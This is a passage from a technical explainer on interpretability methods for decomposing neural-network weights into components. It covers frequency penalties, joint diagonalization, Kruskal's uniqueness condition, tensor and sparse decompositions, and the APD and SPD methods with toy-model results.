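Gibson tested a similar network with 16,384 random circuits, each eight neurons wide, in layers of width 1,280. The test covered one layer, which is enough to check the design because the output has the same format as the input. The construction doesn't directly extend to inputs that need several circuits at once. It proves that merging on this scale is possible, but because the network is hand-built, it doesn't show how often training produces such merging.

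### A charge for frequent use

A merged component has one visible symptom, which is that the network needs it more often than it would need any of the separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty on frequency. Let $s$ be the number of times that the network needs a component in a batch of training data (more exactly, a sum over the batch of its causal importances raised to a power). The component is charged

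$$s\,\log_2(1+s),$$

divided by the size of the batch. Take eight circuits that share a direction, are never needed together, and are needed 127 times each:

| | Eight separate components | One merged component |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per component | 127 | 1,016 |
| Plain count of uses | 1,016 | 1,016 |
| Frequency penalty | 7,112 | about 10,150 |
| Count plus half the penalty | 4,572 | about 6,091 |

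Each use of a separate component adds $\log_2 128 = 7$ to the total, and each use of the merged one adds $\log_2 1017 \approx 9.99$. In general, merging $k$ equally common circuits increases the amount added per use by about $\log_2 k$. The plain count gives no reason to separate the circuits. If some inputs needed two of them at once, it would favour merging, because the merged component would count once and the separate ones twice. The last row of the table uses the weighting that Bushnaq and colleagues chose for their language model. They report that too low a weight tends to produce fewer and more polysemantic components.

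Their argument for the logarithm is based on the precision needed to store a component. Storing it with $b$ bits per number causes an error of roughly $2^{-b}$. If the error does similar harm on every input that needs the component, and none on the others, the total harm grows in proportion to $s$. Keeping it below a fixed limit requires $b$ to grow with $\log_2 s$. The length of a description that lists the needed components separately for each input then grows as $s\log_2 s$. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error and have no reason to think it optimal.

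A weakness of counting within a batch is that it creates little pressure to separate two concepts so rare that they seldom appear in the same batch. When a batch contains only one of the two, the merged and separate versions receive the same penalty on it.

The penalty can also split one concept across several components. Suppose a network has a single response to dogs, $u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top$, where poodles activate only $v_1$ and beagles only $v_2$. This has the same algebraic form as the "cat or car" case, so the penalty favours a separate component for each breed, even if every later layer treats the two alike. The split is an artefact if the network uses the concept "dog" rather than "poodle" and "beagle", but the penalty does not measure which concepts the network uses.

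### Concepts that always occur together

The frequency penalty separates concepts only if they are mostly needed on different inputs. If two concepts share a direction and are needed 127 times each, merging them gives a lower weighted total (the table's last row) once 23 of those uses coincide. If all 127 coincide, the frequency penalty is 1,778 for two components and 889 for one.

Concepts that share no direction can also merge if they always occur together in the same proportions. The SVD of the matrix for negation and French has a sum component, $\tfrac12 (u_N+u_F)(v_N+v_F)^\top$, and a difference component that reads along $v_N-v_F$. If every input that contains either concept is a multiple of $v_N+v_F$, its dot product with $v_N-v_F$ is zero, so the difference component is never needed and the sum component produces the whole output. A decomposition that minimises the number of needed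 components will therefore use this mixture instead of separate components for the two concepts, which would both be needed every time.

The result can arguably be called one concept. Braun and colleagues suggest treating components as steps in the network's algorithm rather than as representations of properties of the input, and two operations that always run together can reasonably count as one step. If the concepts also share a writing direction, so that the network contains only $u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top$, the reading direction can be split into two vectors in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the weights or the data gives a reason to prefer one split over another.

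But the network may later receive other inputs. Suppose that cows stand on grass in every training photograph, and that the network has a separate reading and writing direction for each, with both reading directions perpendicular and of length one. The decomposition reports one component for "cow and grass" and a second that is never needed on the training photographs. For a cow on a beach, the first component alone predicts $\tfrac12(u_{\text{cow}}+u_{\text{grass}})$, but the actual output is $u_{\text{cow}}$, because the second component adds $\tfrac12(u_{\text{cow}}-u_{\text{grass}})$. Here the merged component is a failure, since the network had two separate concepts. If the network had learned only $u\,(v_{\text{cow}}+v_{\text{grass}})^\top$, the beach photograph would produce half the usual response along $u$, as the single component predicts.

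Whether we should count one concept or two in a component depends on how the network behaves when one property appears without the other. If the training data contain no such inputs, researchers have to construct them.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

The opposite problem arises when a concept occupies several dimensions, because no single rank-one component can hold it. For example, a network might store the month as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart, and rotate the point to move to the next month. This rotation has rank two, so any exact split into rank-one components needs at least two of them, and none performs the rotation alone.

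The choice of the two reading directions is largely arbitrary. A component is unnecessary for a month only if its reading direction is perpendicular to that month's point, so each component is necessary for at least ten of the twelve months. Fifteen different pairs of reading directions reach this minimum, and the frequency penalty is the same for all of them. A researcher who examined one component from such a pair might describe it as a detector of every month except April and October.

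*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports this kind of splitting in toy networks. One network stores five concepts in two dimensions, then multiplies the result by an identity matrix, which leaves it unchanged. The method found one component for each concept in the first matrix and two components that together make up the identity matrix. Another network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. The method split its output matrix into 50 components that are active together even when the input contains a single concept. These components don't align with any particular set of directions, and the paper interprets them as pieces of one 50-dimensional mechanism. An earlier method by Braun and colleagues split the same matrix into about 100 components, one per input concept. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes that result to a badly chosen setting for the number of active components.

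Because the pieces of a multidimensional concept tend to be needed together, it is possible to reassemble them afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues group components by minimising a description length, in which a group costs

$$s\,(\log_2 k + \alpha r),$$

where $s$ is the number of inputs that need any part of the group, $k$ the number of groups, $r$ the group's total rank and $\alpha$ a weight that the researcher chooses. Let $q$ be the share of one component's uses on which the other is needed too. For two equally common components and large $k$, merging lowers the total cost if

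$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups, the limit on $\alpha$ is about 6.6 for $q=0.5$ and about 60 for $q=0.9$. The two month components have $q=0.8$ if all months are equally common, so they merge for any $\alpha$ below about 27. The limit grows without bound as $q$ approaches 1, so components that are always needed together merge for any $\alpha$.

This grouping relies only on which components are needed together. It will reunite the two halves of the month, but it will also join a cow detector to a grass detector if cows and grass always appear together in the training photographs.

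## What tensors and sparsity add to a matrix decomposition

A weight matrix can be split into components in many ways, and the SVD picks one by requiring perpendicular directions. Two other approaches narrow the choice without this requirement. One is to use several matrices built from the same components. Stacking them gives a tensor, whose third index often leaves only one possible split. The other is to assume that the right split is sparse in some respect and search for the sparsest one.

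### Joint diagonalization of two slices

A bilinear layer supplies a suitable stack, because it has one interaction matrix for each output. Take two outputs that depend on the same two concepts, with reading directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, about 53 degrees apart. The first output weights the concepts equally, and the second gives concept 1 double weight:

$$Q_1 = v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_2 = 2\,v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

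Each matrix is a slice of the tensor. The eigenvectors of $Q_1$ point along $v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$, so both mix the two concepts equally, like the singular vectors in the example of negation and French. The eigenvectors of $Q_2$ miss as well: one is 15 degrees from $v_1$ and the other 51 degrees from $v_2$. But combining the slices gives

$$Q_2Q_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -0.75\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

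and the eigenvectors of this matrix are $(1,0)$, with eigenvalue 2, and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with eigenvalue 1. These are exactly $v_1$ and $v_2$.

To see why, put $v_1$ and $v_2$ into the columns of a matrix $V$. Then $Q_1 = VD_1V^\top$ and $Q_2 = VD_2V^\top$, where the diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ hold the weights, and

$$Q_2Q_1^{-1} = V\,D_2D_1^{-1}\,V^{-1}.$$

The eigenvectors of a matrix of this form are the columns of $V$, whether or not they are perpendicular, and its eigenvalues are the ratios of the weights, here 2 and 1. A single slice can be split along many different sets of directions. With two slices, the same set must make both weight matrices diagonal, so if the ratios differ, the directions are fixed except for their order and scale.

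If the second output used both concepts in the same proportion as the first, $Q_2$ would be a multiple of $Q_1$. The product $Q_2Q_1^{-1}$ would then be a multiple of the identity, so every direction would be an eigenvector and the second slice would add no information. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016) proves the general case, notes that people in many fields have rediscovered the idea, and extends it to more than two slices by taking two random mixtures of them.

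When the ratios are nearly equal, small errors can change the computed directions a lot. Suppose the second output gives concept 1 a weight of 1.01 instead of 2, and both off-diagonal entries of $Q_2$ are too large by 0.01. The computed directions then lie at 29 and 128 degrees, while the true ones lie at 0 and 53. With a weight of 2, the same error turns each direction by only about 0.6 degrees. So joint diagonalization also requires a gap, but between ratios of weights instead of between strengths, and it works even when concepts overlap.

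It does not help with three concepts in a plane. For *any* three different directions in a plane, weighted sums of the matrices $v_1v_1^\top$, $v_2v_2^\top$ and $v_3v_3^\top$ give every symmetric 2-by-2 matrix. Three arbitrary directions therefore fit the interaction matrices exactly, whatever those matrices are and however many outputs there are.

### Kruskal's uniqueness condition

Write $u\otimes v\otimes w$ for the tensor with entries $u_o v_i w_j$. A CP decomposition writes a third-order tensor as a sum of such rank-one terms,

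$$T = \sum_{m=1}^{r} u_m \otimes v_m \otimes w_m ,$$

and the smallest possible $r$ is the rank of the tensor. For a bilinear layer, $u_m$ is a writing direction, and $v_m$ and $w_m$ are two reading directions whose products with the input the layer multiplies.

Joseph Kruskal found a condition under which this split is unique. It uses the k-rank of a list of vectors, the largest number $k$ such that *every* choice of $k$ vectors from the list is linearly independent. Three vectors in a plane have k-rank 2 if no two of them are parallel, and k-rank 1 if two are. Let $k_u$, $k_v$ and $k_w$ be the k-ranks of the three lists of directions. If

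$$k_u + k_v + k_w \ge 2r + 2,$$

then the tensor has rank $r$, and there is no other way to write it with $r$ terms, apart from changing their order and moving scalar factors between the three vectors of a term.

The two-slice example has $r=2$ and writing directions $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$. All three k-ranks are 2, so their sum is 6, exactly the minimum the condition requires. If both outputs used the concepts in equal proportions, the writing directions would be parallel and the sum would be 5. An ordinary matrix is a tensor with one slice, so one of its k-ranks is 1 and the sum is at most $2r+1$, below the required $2r+2$.

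For a $d$-by-$d$-by-$d$ tensor with $r$ components whose directions are in general position, each k-rank is the smaller of $r$ and $d$. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) uses this to show that the decomposition is unique for any $r$ from 2 up to $1.5d-1$. At $d=10$ the limit is 14 components, four more than could be mutually perpendicular. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) states the condition for any number of indices. The limit rises with more indices, reaching 18 for four indices of size 10.

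"General position" is a real restriction, because the condition fails as soon as two components share a direction. Sharing is less harmful than in a matrix, though, where one common direction is enough for two components to merge. Two tensor components merge only if they share two of their three directions:

$$u\otimes v\otimes w_1 + u\otimes v\otimes w_2 = u\otimes v\otimes (w_1+w_2).$$

If two components share only the vector $u$, their sum is the outer product of $u$ with the rank-two matrix $v_1w_1^\top + v_2w_2^\top$. They remain two components, but that matrix, like any rank-two matrix, can be split into two rank-one terms in many ways.

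### More components, noise and computational cost

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a tensor can have a unique decomposition at ranks well above those it covers. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) compares what mathematicians have proved about uniqueness with what they can compute. The table applies the limits to $n=512$, a typical size for a small language model. The formulas hold for large $n$, and some have unspecified constants, so the numbers only indicate rough scale.

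| Result for an $n$-by-$n$-by-$n$ tensor | Limit on components | $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
| Joint diagonalization | $n$ | 512 |
| Koiran's algorithm (2024) | $4n/3$ | 682 |
| Kruskal's condition (uniqueness only) | $1.5n-1$ | 767 |
| Algorithm of Kothari and colleagues | just under $2n$ | about 1,020 |
| Algorithms for random components | about $n^{1.5}$ | about 11,600 |
| Uniqueness for almost all components | $cn^2$ with $c<1$ | a fraction of 262,144 |

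For a wide range of component counts, a tensor's decomposition is almost always unique, but no known efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find it. Algorithms that assume random components can handle more of them, because random directions are nearly perpendicular. This is a strong assumption about a trained network, where related concepts may well have related directions.

Arbitrary tensors are harder to handle. Computing their rank is NP-hard, as is finding the best rank-one approximation, so no fast method is likely to exist for all cases of either problem. Random tensors of the same size can also differ in rank. A 2-by-2-by-2 tensor with normally distributed random entries has rank 2 with probability $\pi/4$, about 79 per cent, and rank 3 otherwise.

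Approximation causes a further problem that matrices do not have. A matrix always has a best approximation of any given rank, but a tensor may have none. *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* gives the example

$$X = u\otimes u\otimes v + u\otimes v\otimes u + v\otimes u\otimes u,$$

which has rank 3, although the two-term tensor

$$X_n = n\,\big(u+\tfrac1n v\big)\otimes\big(u+\tfrac1n v\big)\otimes\big(u+\tfrac1n v\big) - n\,u\otimes u\otimes u$$

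comes as close to it as one likes. For perpendicular $u$ and $v$ of length one, $n=100$ gives a relative error of about 1 per cent, from two nearly identical components of strength about 100 and opposite sign. A larger $n$ gives a better fit and stronger components. Anyone who examined one of these components in a trained layer would be looking at something that the other almost completely cancels. Penalising large components stops the divergence, but the paper warns that unjustified penalties may produce "artificial results and a false sense of security".

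A tensor that satisfies Kruskal's condition exactly should not have this problem. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) states in its title that for such tensors the number of terms needed for arbitrarily close approximation equals the rank. A truncated or noisy weight tensor may not satisfy the condition. Robust versions of Kruskal's theorem exist, but Kothari and colleagues leave open how their algorithm responds to noise. In practice, people often fit the components by alternating least squares, which holds two of the three lists of directions fixed, solves for the third by linear regression, and repeats with each list in turn. The overall problem is not convex, so different starting points may lead to different components.

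### Higher-order SVD

Some tensor methods keep the ambiguity of a matrix. The Tucker decomposition combines every direction on one list with every direction on the others:

$$T = \sum_{p,q,s} g_{pqs}\; u_p\otimes v_q\otimes w_s .$$

CP is the special case of Tucker in which the core $g$, the table of combination weights, is zero unless $p=q=s$. Without this restriction, one can rotate the directions and undo the rotation by changing the core, so *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* describes Tucker as at least as ambiguous as matrix decomposition.

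Higher-order SVD resolves the ambiguity the same way ordinary SVD does, by requiring perpendicular directions. Pearce and colleagues use a simple version for bilinear layers. They flatten each interaction matrix into one row of a larger matrix, compute the SVD of that larger matrix, and reshape each input-side singular vector back into an interaction matrix. They then decompose each of these interaction matrices into eigenvectors.

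Flattening $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ gives a 2-by-4 matrix with singular values 3.01 and 0.31. When reshaped into matrices, the stronger component has eigenvectors at 18 and 108 degrees, and the weaker one has eigenvectors at 69 and 159 degrees. None of these matches $v_1$ at 0 degrees or $v_2$ at 53 degrees, although $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ together determine both exactly. Flattening treats the entries of each interaction matrix as unrelated numbers, so it loses the information that the matrix is a sum of a few rank-one matrices.

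The computation is fast, always has an answer, and needs no prior choice of output direction. On a classifier of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that the top output direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line from those with a horizontal one. They considered this not much more interpretable than analyzing each digit separately.

Other tensor formats leave even more freedom. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) replaces a layer with a chain of small tensors and points out that one such layer is equivalent to several different stacks of linear layers. The paper presents these stacks as additional views of the same computation, and reports that the internal features are not inherently more selective for particular classes than an ordinary layer's.

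### Why an exact decomposition may return the neurons

CP decomposition seems ideal for bilinear layers, since it allows overlapping directions and often has a unique answer. But a bilinear layer already comes with a decomposition of this type. If $P$ is the matrix that maps the neurons to the layer's output, the tensor of the layer is

$$T_{oij} = \sum_a P_{oa}\,W_{1,ai}\,W_{2,aj},$$

which has one rank-one term for each neuron $a$. If no other split has so few terms, an exact CP decomposition will return the neurons. This is an inference from the uniqueness theorems and does not come from a published experiment.

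At typical sizes, the neurons could well be the only exact decomposition. For example, the six-layer language model that Pearce and colleagues trained has 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons per layer. The number of neurons exceeds the first four limits in the table but is less than 1 per cent of $n^2$. The lack of a suitable algorithm hardly matters, because anyone can read the neurons off the weights.

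Neurons can be polysemantic, and uniqueness does not change that. Suppose a neuron computes

$$(x_1+x_3)(x_2+x_4) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_1x_4 + x_3x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for a negation and a positive adjective in ordinary prose, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ for an open bracket and a variable name in program code. If prose and code never appear together, the last two products are always zero, and the neuron responds to two unrelated combinations. CP decomposition counts it as one component. A split with one term for each combination would also have to include the two products that never matter, which makes four terms instead of one. Here the criterion of using the fewest terms favours the polysemantic answer. Allowing more terms than the rank would make room for the separate combinations, but it also gives up uniqueness unless one adds further conditions.

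There is a complication, because only the symmetric part of each interaction matrix affects the output. With reading directions $v$ and $w$, the symmetric part of a neuron is

$$\tfrac12\,(vw^\top + wv^\top) = \tfrac14\,(v+w)(v+w)^\top - \tfrac14\,(v-w)(v-w)^\top ,$$

which has rank two unless $v$ and $w$ are parallel. Both terms on the right share the neuron's writing direction, so the k-rank of the writing directions is 1 and Kruskal's condition fails for the whole tensor. The split is indeed ambiguous: replacing $v$ by $2v$ and $w$ by $\tfrac12w$ leaves the neuron unchanged but gives two different terms. The proper unit is then the pair of terms, and *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) studies blocks of this shape. A unique answer in blocks would again return the neurons, because the product $(v^\top x)(w^\top x)$ has only one factorisation into two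 linear parts, up to scale and order.

CP decomposition could still reveal something new if the layer has more neurons than necessary. For example, two neurons that share both reading directions merge into a single term whose output is the sum of theirs. If training leaves many such redundancies, the rank is lower than the number of neurons, and the shortest decomposition simplifies the layer. In a trained layer, the redundancy will usually be only approximate, so the difficulties of approximating a tensor apply again.

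### Few nonzero entries

The uniqueness theorems assume nothing about how often a component is active or how many nonzero entries its directions have. Such assumptions can help choose among exact splits, including splits with more components than the rank. But "sparse" can describe the entries of a direction, the components in use on one input, or the interactions between directions, and each needs its own method.

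Varimax, a method from factor analysis, rotates perpendicular directions, such as the reading directions of an SVD, to maximise the variance of their squared entries. This favours directions with few large entries. For directions of length one, it is the same as maximising the sum of the fourth powers of the entries. The SVD of the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ has reading directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, for which the sum is 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and raises the sum to 2. To keep the split exact, the writing directions become $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which are not perpendicular. The result is the column split, which separates negation from French.

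This works with the weights alone, but only if the coordinates are meaningful and the reading directions are perpendicular. A rotation cannot produce $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0.6,0.8)$ from a perpendicular pair. If the coordinates are arbitrary, as they are between two linear maps with nothing separating them, a direction with few nonzero entries is no more natural than any other.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses data in place of meaningful coordinates. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If the concepts are uncorrelated, this makes their directions perpendicular, even if they overlapped before, so ICA only has to find a rotation. It chooses the one that makes the readings least like a bell curve. This works because a concept that is usually absent produces many zeros and a few large values, while a mixture of several concepts produces readings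 closer to a bell curve.

One common measure is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve. Two independent concepts that are each present 5 per cent of the time have an excess kurtosis of about 15, while their sum and difference each have about 7.5. The sum and difference are uncorrelated, so an SVD of the data does not favour the original concepts over them, but ICA does. This measure fails for concepts present about 21 per cent of the time, because their excess kurtosis is zero.

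Standard ICA recovers the directions if the concepts are statistically independent, at most one of them has a bell-curve distribution, and there are no more concepts than dimensions. ICA is closely related to tensor decomposition. The averages of products of three or four activations form a tensor, and Kothari and colleagues note that decomposing such tensors can recover the hidden variables of a statistical model. Here the data supply the extra indices that a single weight matrix lacks. One can also run ICA on the weights alone by treating the rows of a matrix as data. The independence assumption then concerns how weights vary from row to row, which has little bearing on whether the concepts occur independently in the inputs.

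### Few components per input

Sparse dictionary learning can represent more concepts than the activation space has dimensions. It writes an activation vector as $x = \sum_m f_m d_m$, where the $d_m$ are dictionary directions and only a few of the coefficients $f_m$ are nonzero.

Suppose first that the dictionary is known. If at most $s$ coefficients are nonzero, they are unique whenever the dictionary's k-rank, which also appears in Kruskal's condition, is at least $2s$. This is because the difference between two sums with at most $s$ nonzero coefficients each involves at most $2s$ directions, and if these are linearly independent, the difference is zero only when all the coefficients agree. In 512 dimensions, a dictionary in general position has k-rank 512, so the coefficients are unique with up to 256 concepts active at once, however many the dictionary contains.

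Finding the coefficients in practice requires a larger width, which depends on the method. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map can recover every combination of active concepts only if the width grows nearly as fast as the square of the number of active concepts. With a suitable encoding, sparse optimisation needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

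The dictionary itself is harder to identify. Consider three concepts in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If each input contains one concept, the activations lie on three lines, which are the dictionary. The activations therefore identify the dictionary in this case, which the weight matrix $1.5\,I$ could not. If inputs often contain two concepts at once, the activations fill the plane, and since the k-rank is only 2, the coefficients are no longer unique. In more dimensions, pairs of concepts produce planes, and a concept that appears in several pairs lies where their planes meet. Recovery therefore needs enough examples and enough different combinations. For example, if cows always stand on grass, the data contain only the joint direction of the two concepts.

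A good score on standard evaluations does not prove that a method has found the right dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe work in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, the small networks researchers usually use to find a dictionary, but kept their directions close to the random starting values. These autoencoders still scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

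A dictionary of activations also does not by itself decompose the weights. $W$ maps each $d_m$ to $Wd_m$, but the coefficient $f_m$ comes from a nonlinear search, whereas a rank-one component's reading must be the product of the input with a fixed vector. In the example of three directions in a plane, the identity matrix can be split exactly into the components $\tfrac23 d_md_m^\top$. On an input that contains only concept 1, their readings are $\tfrac23$, $-\tfrac13$ and $-\tfrac13$, so all three are active in the local sense. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising the number of components *needed* to produce the output, which requires the training data as well as the weights.

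### Few interactions

In a bilinear layer, one can also look for directions that have few interactions with each other. Sparse tensor factorization does this by fitting a Tucker decomposition with as many zeros in its core as possible. CP decomposition is an extreme case, since each direction on one list interacts with only one direction on each of the other lists.

A small number of interactions is not by itself evidence that a decomposition has separated concepts. A 512 × 512 interaction matrix generally contains 131,328 different pairs, counting each coordinate paired with itself. Pearce and colleagues point out that each eigenvector of the matrix interacts only with itself, which leaves at most 512 terms. This is true of every interaction matrix, including those whose eigenvectors mix concepts.

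The count can nevertheless help in certain cases. For the output $x_1x_2$, the original coordinates need one interaction. The eigenvectors need two, because

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

For $Q_1$ alone, counting interactions does not distinguish the correct directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, from the eigenvectors, since both pairs give two. With $Q_2$ included, $v_1$ and $v_2$ require four interactions, two for each output. The eigenvectors of $Q_1$ require five, two for $Q_1$ and three for $Q_2$, because $Q_2$ also has an interaction between them. As in joint diagonalization, the second output makes it possible to identify the directions the layer shares.

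If the core is diagonal, the factorization is unique when Kruskal's condition holds. If different directions also interact, this condition no longer applies, and only the sparsity of the core distinguishes one Tucker decomposition from another. The decomposition can be fitted using only the weights, but data is needed to find which interactions actually occur. For example, in the neuron that responds to both prose and code, two of the four products are always zero on real inputs.

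Pearce and colleagues bring in data by rewriting the tensor in terms of dictionary directions that sparse autoencoders have learned from the activations before and after the layer. Each entry measures how strongly two input concepts jointly drive one output concept, and on a given input only the entries for active concepts contribute. The result depends on the quality of the dictionaries. To avoid relying on them, and to drop the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular, they also propose applying sparse dictionary learning directly to the bilinear tensor, but they do not test this.

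### Applications to trained networks

Few studies so far have used tensor methods to interpret trained weights. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey covering topics from tokenization to compression, finds only three substantive works on interpretability, including the study of bilinear layers by Pearce and colleagues. The three works analyse such different objects that the survey does not compare them in a table.

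Researchers have since extended the approach from single layers to deeper networks, for instance in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) by Dooms, Gauderis, Wiggins and Oramas. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) builds on work by Dooms and colleagues on stacks of bilinear layers and adds a bilinear form of attention. The output of this attention is a polynomial of degree five in the input. According to the paper, transformers of this kind perform about as well as standard ones on language tasks.

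The tensors grow quickly with depth. Two stacked bilinear layers compute products of four inputs, so their joint tensor has five indices. At 512 dimensions it has about 35 trillion entries, while the two layers, with 2,048 neurons each, have only about 6 million weights in total. Any method for deep networks therefore has to work with the layers' weights directly, without writing out the full tensor.

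*When Are Two Networks the Same?* uses the tensors to compare networks, which is easier than splitting one network into concepts. Reordering the neurons of a bilinear layer, or swapping the two reading directions of a neuron, changes the weight matrices but not the symmetrised tensor. A comparison of tensors is therefore unaffected by these differences, and it doesn't require deciding what the right components are.

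## Trained toy networks whose mechanisms are known

Toy networks let researchers check directly whether a decomposition has found the right components, which they can't do in a large network because nobody knows what the right components are. An experimenter chooses which concepts occur in the data, trains a network small enough to analyze by hand, and scores a decomposition by how closely it matches the result of that analysis.

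Researchers used tests of this kind to develop two weight-decomposition methods, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD, published January 2025) and its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD, published June 2025). Both aim to express the network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which the network needs on each input. They differ mainly in how they determine which components those are.

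### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun and colleagues flatten all the weights of a network into one vector $\theta$ and write it as a sum of components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each with as many entries as $\theta$. A component can therefore include weights from several matrices and have any rank.

For each input, APD estimates from gradients how much every component matters:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac1d \sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

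Here $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs and $i$ runs over all the weights. The inner sum predicts how far output $o$ would move if component $c$ disappeared, assuming that outputs change in proportion to the weights. APD keeps the $k$ components with the largest attributions, where $k$ is an average over a batch so that some inputs can use more than others. It adds these components up to a reduced set of weights $\kappa(x)$, runs the network again with only those, and adjusts all components to lower three losses:

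$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithful}} = \sum_i\Big(\theta_i-\sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{minimal}} = D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta),\,f(x\,|\,\kappa(x))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{simple}} = \sum_{c\ \text{kept}}\ \sum_{l,m}\lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}.$$

$D$ measures the distance between two outputs, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in layer $l$. The exponent $p$ is 1 or slightly less, which makes the sum a smooth stand-in for rank.

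Without the faithfulness loss, the components could produce the right outputs through a computation that the network does not perform. Without the minimality loss, any simple pieces that sum to the network's weights would satisfy the other two losses, including the individual weights themselves. Without the simplicity loss, a single component could contain the entire network, since it would equal the network's weights and be enough for every input.

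Braun and colleagues describe a loophole that the three losses still leave. A decomposition could consist of expert networks, each good at one task but unrelated to how the original network works, plus a last component equal to $\theta$ minus their sum. The components would then sum to $\theta$, and one expert would be enough for each input. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues require that unneeded components be removable in any combination, but APD doesn't test this directly and relies on its attributions instead.

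A gradient-based attribution can be zero for a component even when removing that component would change the output. Suppose two components contribute 2 and $-3$ to the input of a neuron that replaces negative values with zero. The neuron receives $-1$ and outputs zero. Slightly changing either component leaves the output at zero, so both attributions are zero. But removing the component that contributes $-3$ raises the output to 2.

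APD is also expensive, because each component takes as much memory as the whole network.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one components $u_cv_c^\top$, and the split may be overcomplete. It replaces the attributions with a learned causal importance. For each component, a very small network $\gamma_c$ receives one number, the product of the current activation vector $a$ with the component's reading direction, and returns

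$$g_c(x) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(v_c^\top a)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the component by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ random between 0 and 1},$$

and runs the network with the components scaled in this way. A component with importance 1 always stays whole. One with importance 0.3 keeps a random share of its strength between 30 and 100 per cent, and one with importance 0 can keep anything from nothing to all of it. If the output changes, either the predicted importance was too low or the components themselves are wrong, and training adjusts both.

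The full loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{faithful}} + \beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{random}} + \beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{random, one layer}} + \beta_3\sum_c g_c^{\,p}.$$

The faithfulness term is the same as in APD. $\mathcal L_{\text{random}}$ measures how far the randomly reduced network's output is from the original network's, so it penalises treating a needed component as unimportant. It also rules out the expert networks as a solution, because random fractions of all the idle experts would together outweigh the one in use. Scaling every component at once makes this signal noisy, so another term reduces the components of only one layer at a time. The last term prevents the trivial solution of giving every component an importance of 1.

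Splitting a component into two identical halves would double the importance penalty. Removing either half would change the output, so both would have an importance of about 1.

SPD also needs no simplicity loss. In APD, that loss penalises the singular values, so it favours components that are slightly too weak, and other components have to make up the difference. SPD's penalty depends on how often the network needs a component, not on the component's strength.

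Random reduction is a weak test of rare combinations. If 100 components are unimportant on some input, the chance that the random factors reduce all of them below half strength at the same time is $2^{-100}$. Bushnaq and colleagues later added a search for damaging combinations. Each $\gamma_c$ also receives only its own component's reading, but *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* raises the possibility that judging importance correctly requires information from later layers.

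### Recovering concepts stored in too few dimensions

The simplest test is the toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, which computes

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $W$ squeezes the inputs into fewer dimensions and $W^\top$ expands them again. In these tests each concept has its own input coordinate and is present 5 per cent of the time. The expected components are the columns of $W$, written as $w_c e_c^\top$, where $e_c$ has a 1 at position $c$ and zeros elsewhere.

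Both papers score recovery by matching each column of $W$ to the component whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction. The direction score is the average cosine between the matched columns, and the length score is the average ratio of their lengths. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both.

| Network | Method | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 concepts in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
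| 40 concepts in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 5 in 2 | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 in 10 | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | SPD | 1.000 | 1.031 |

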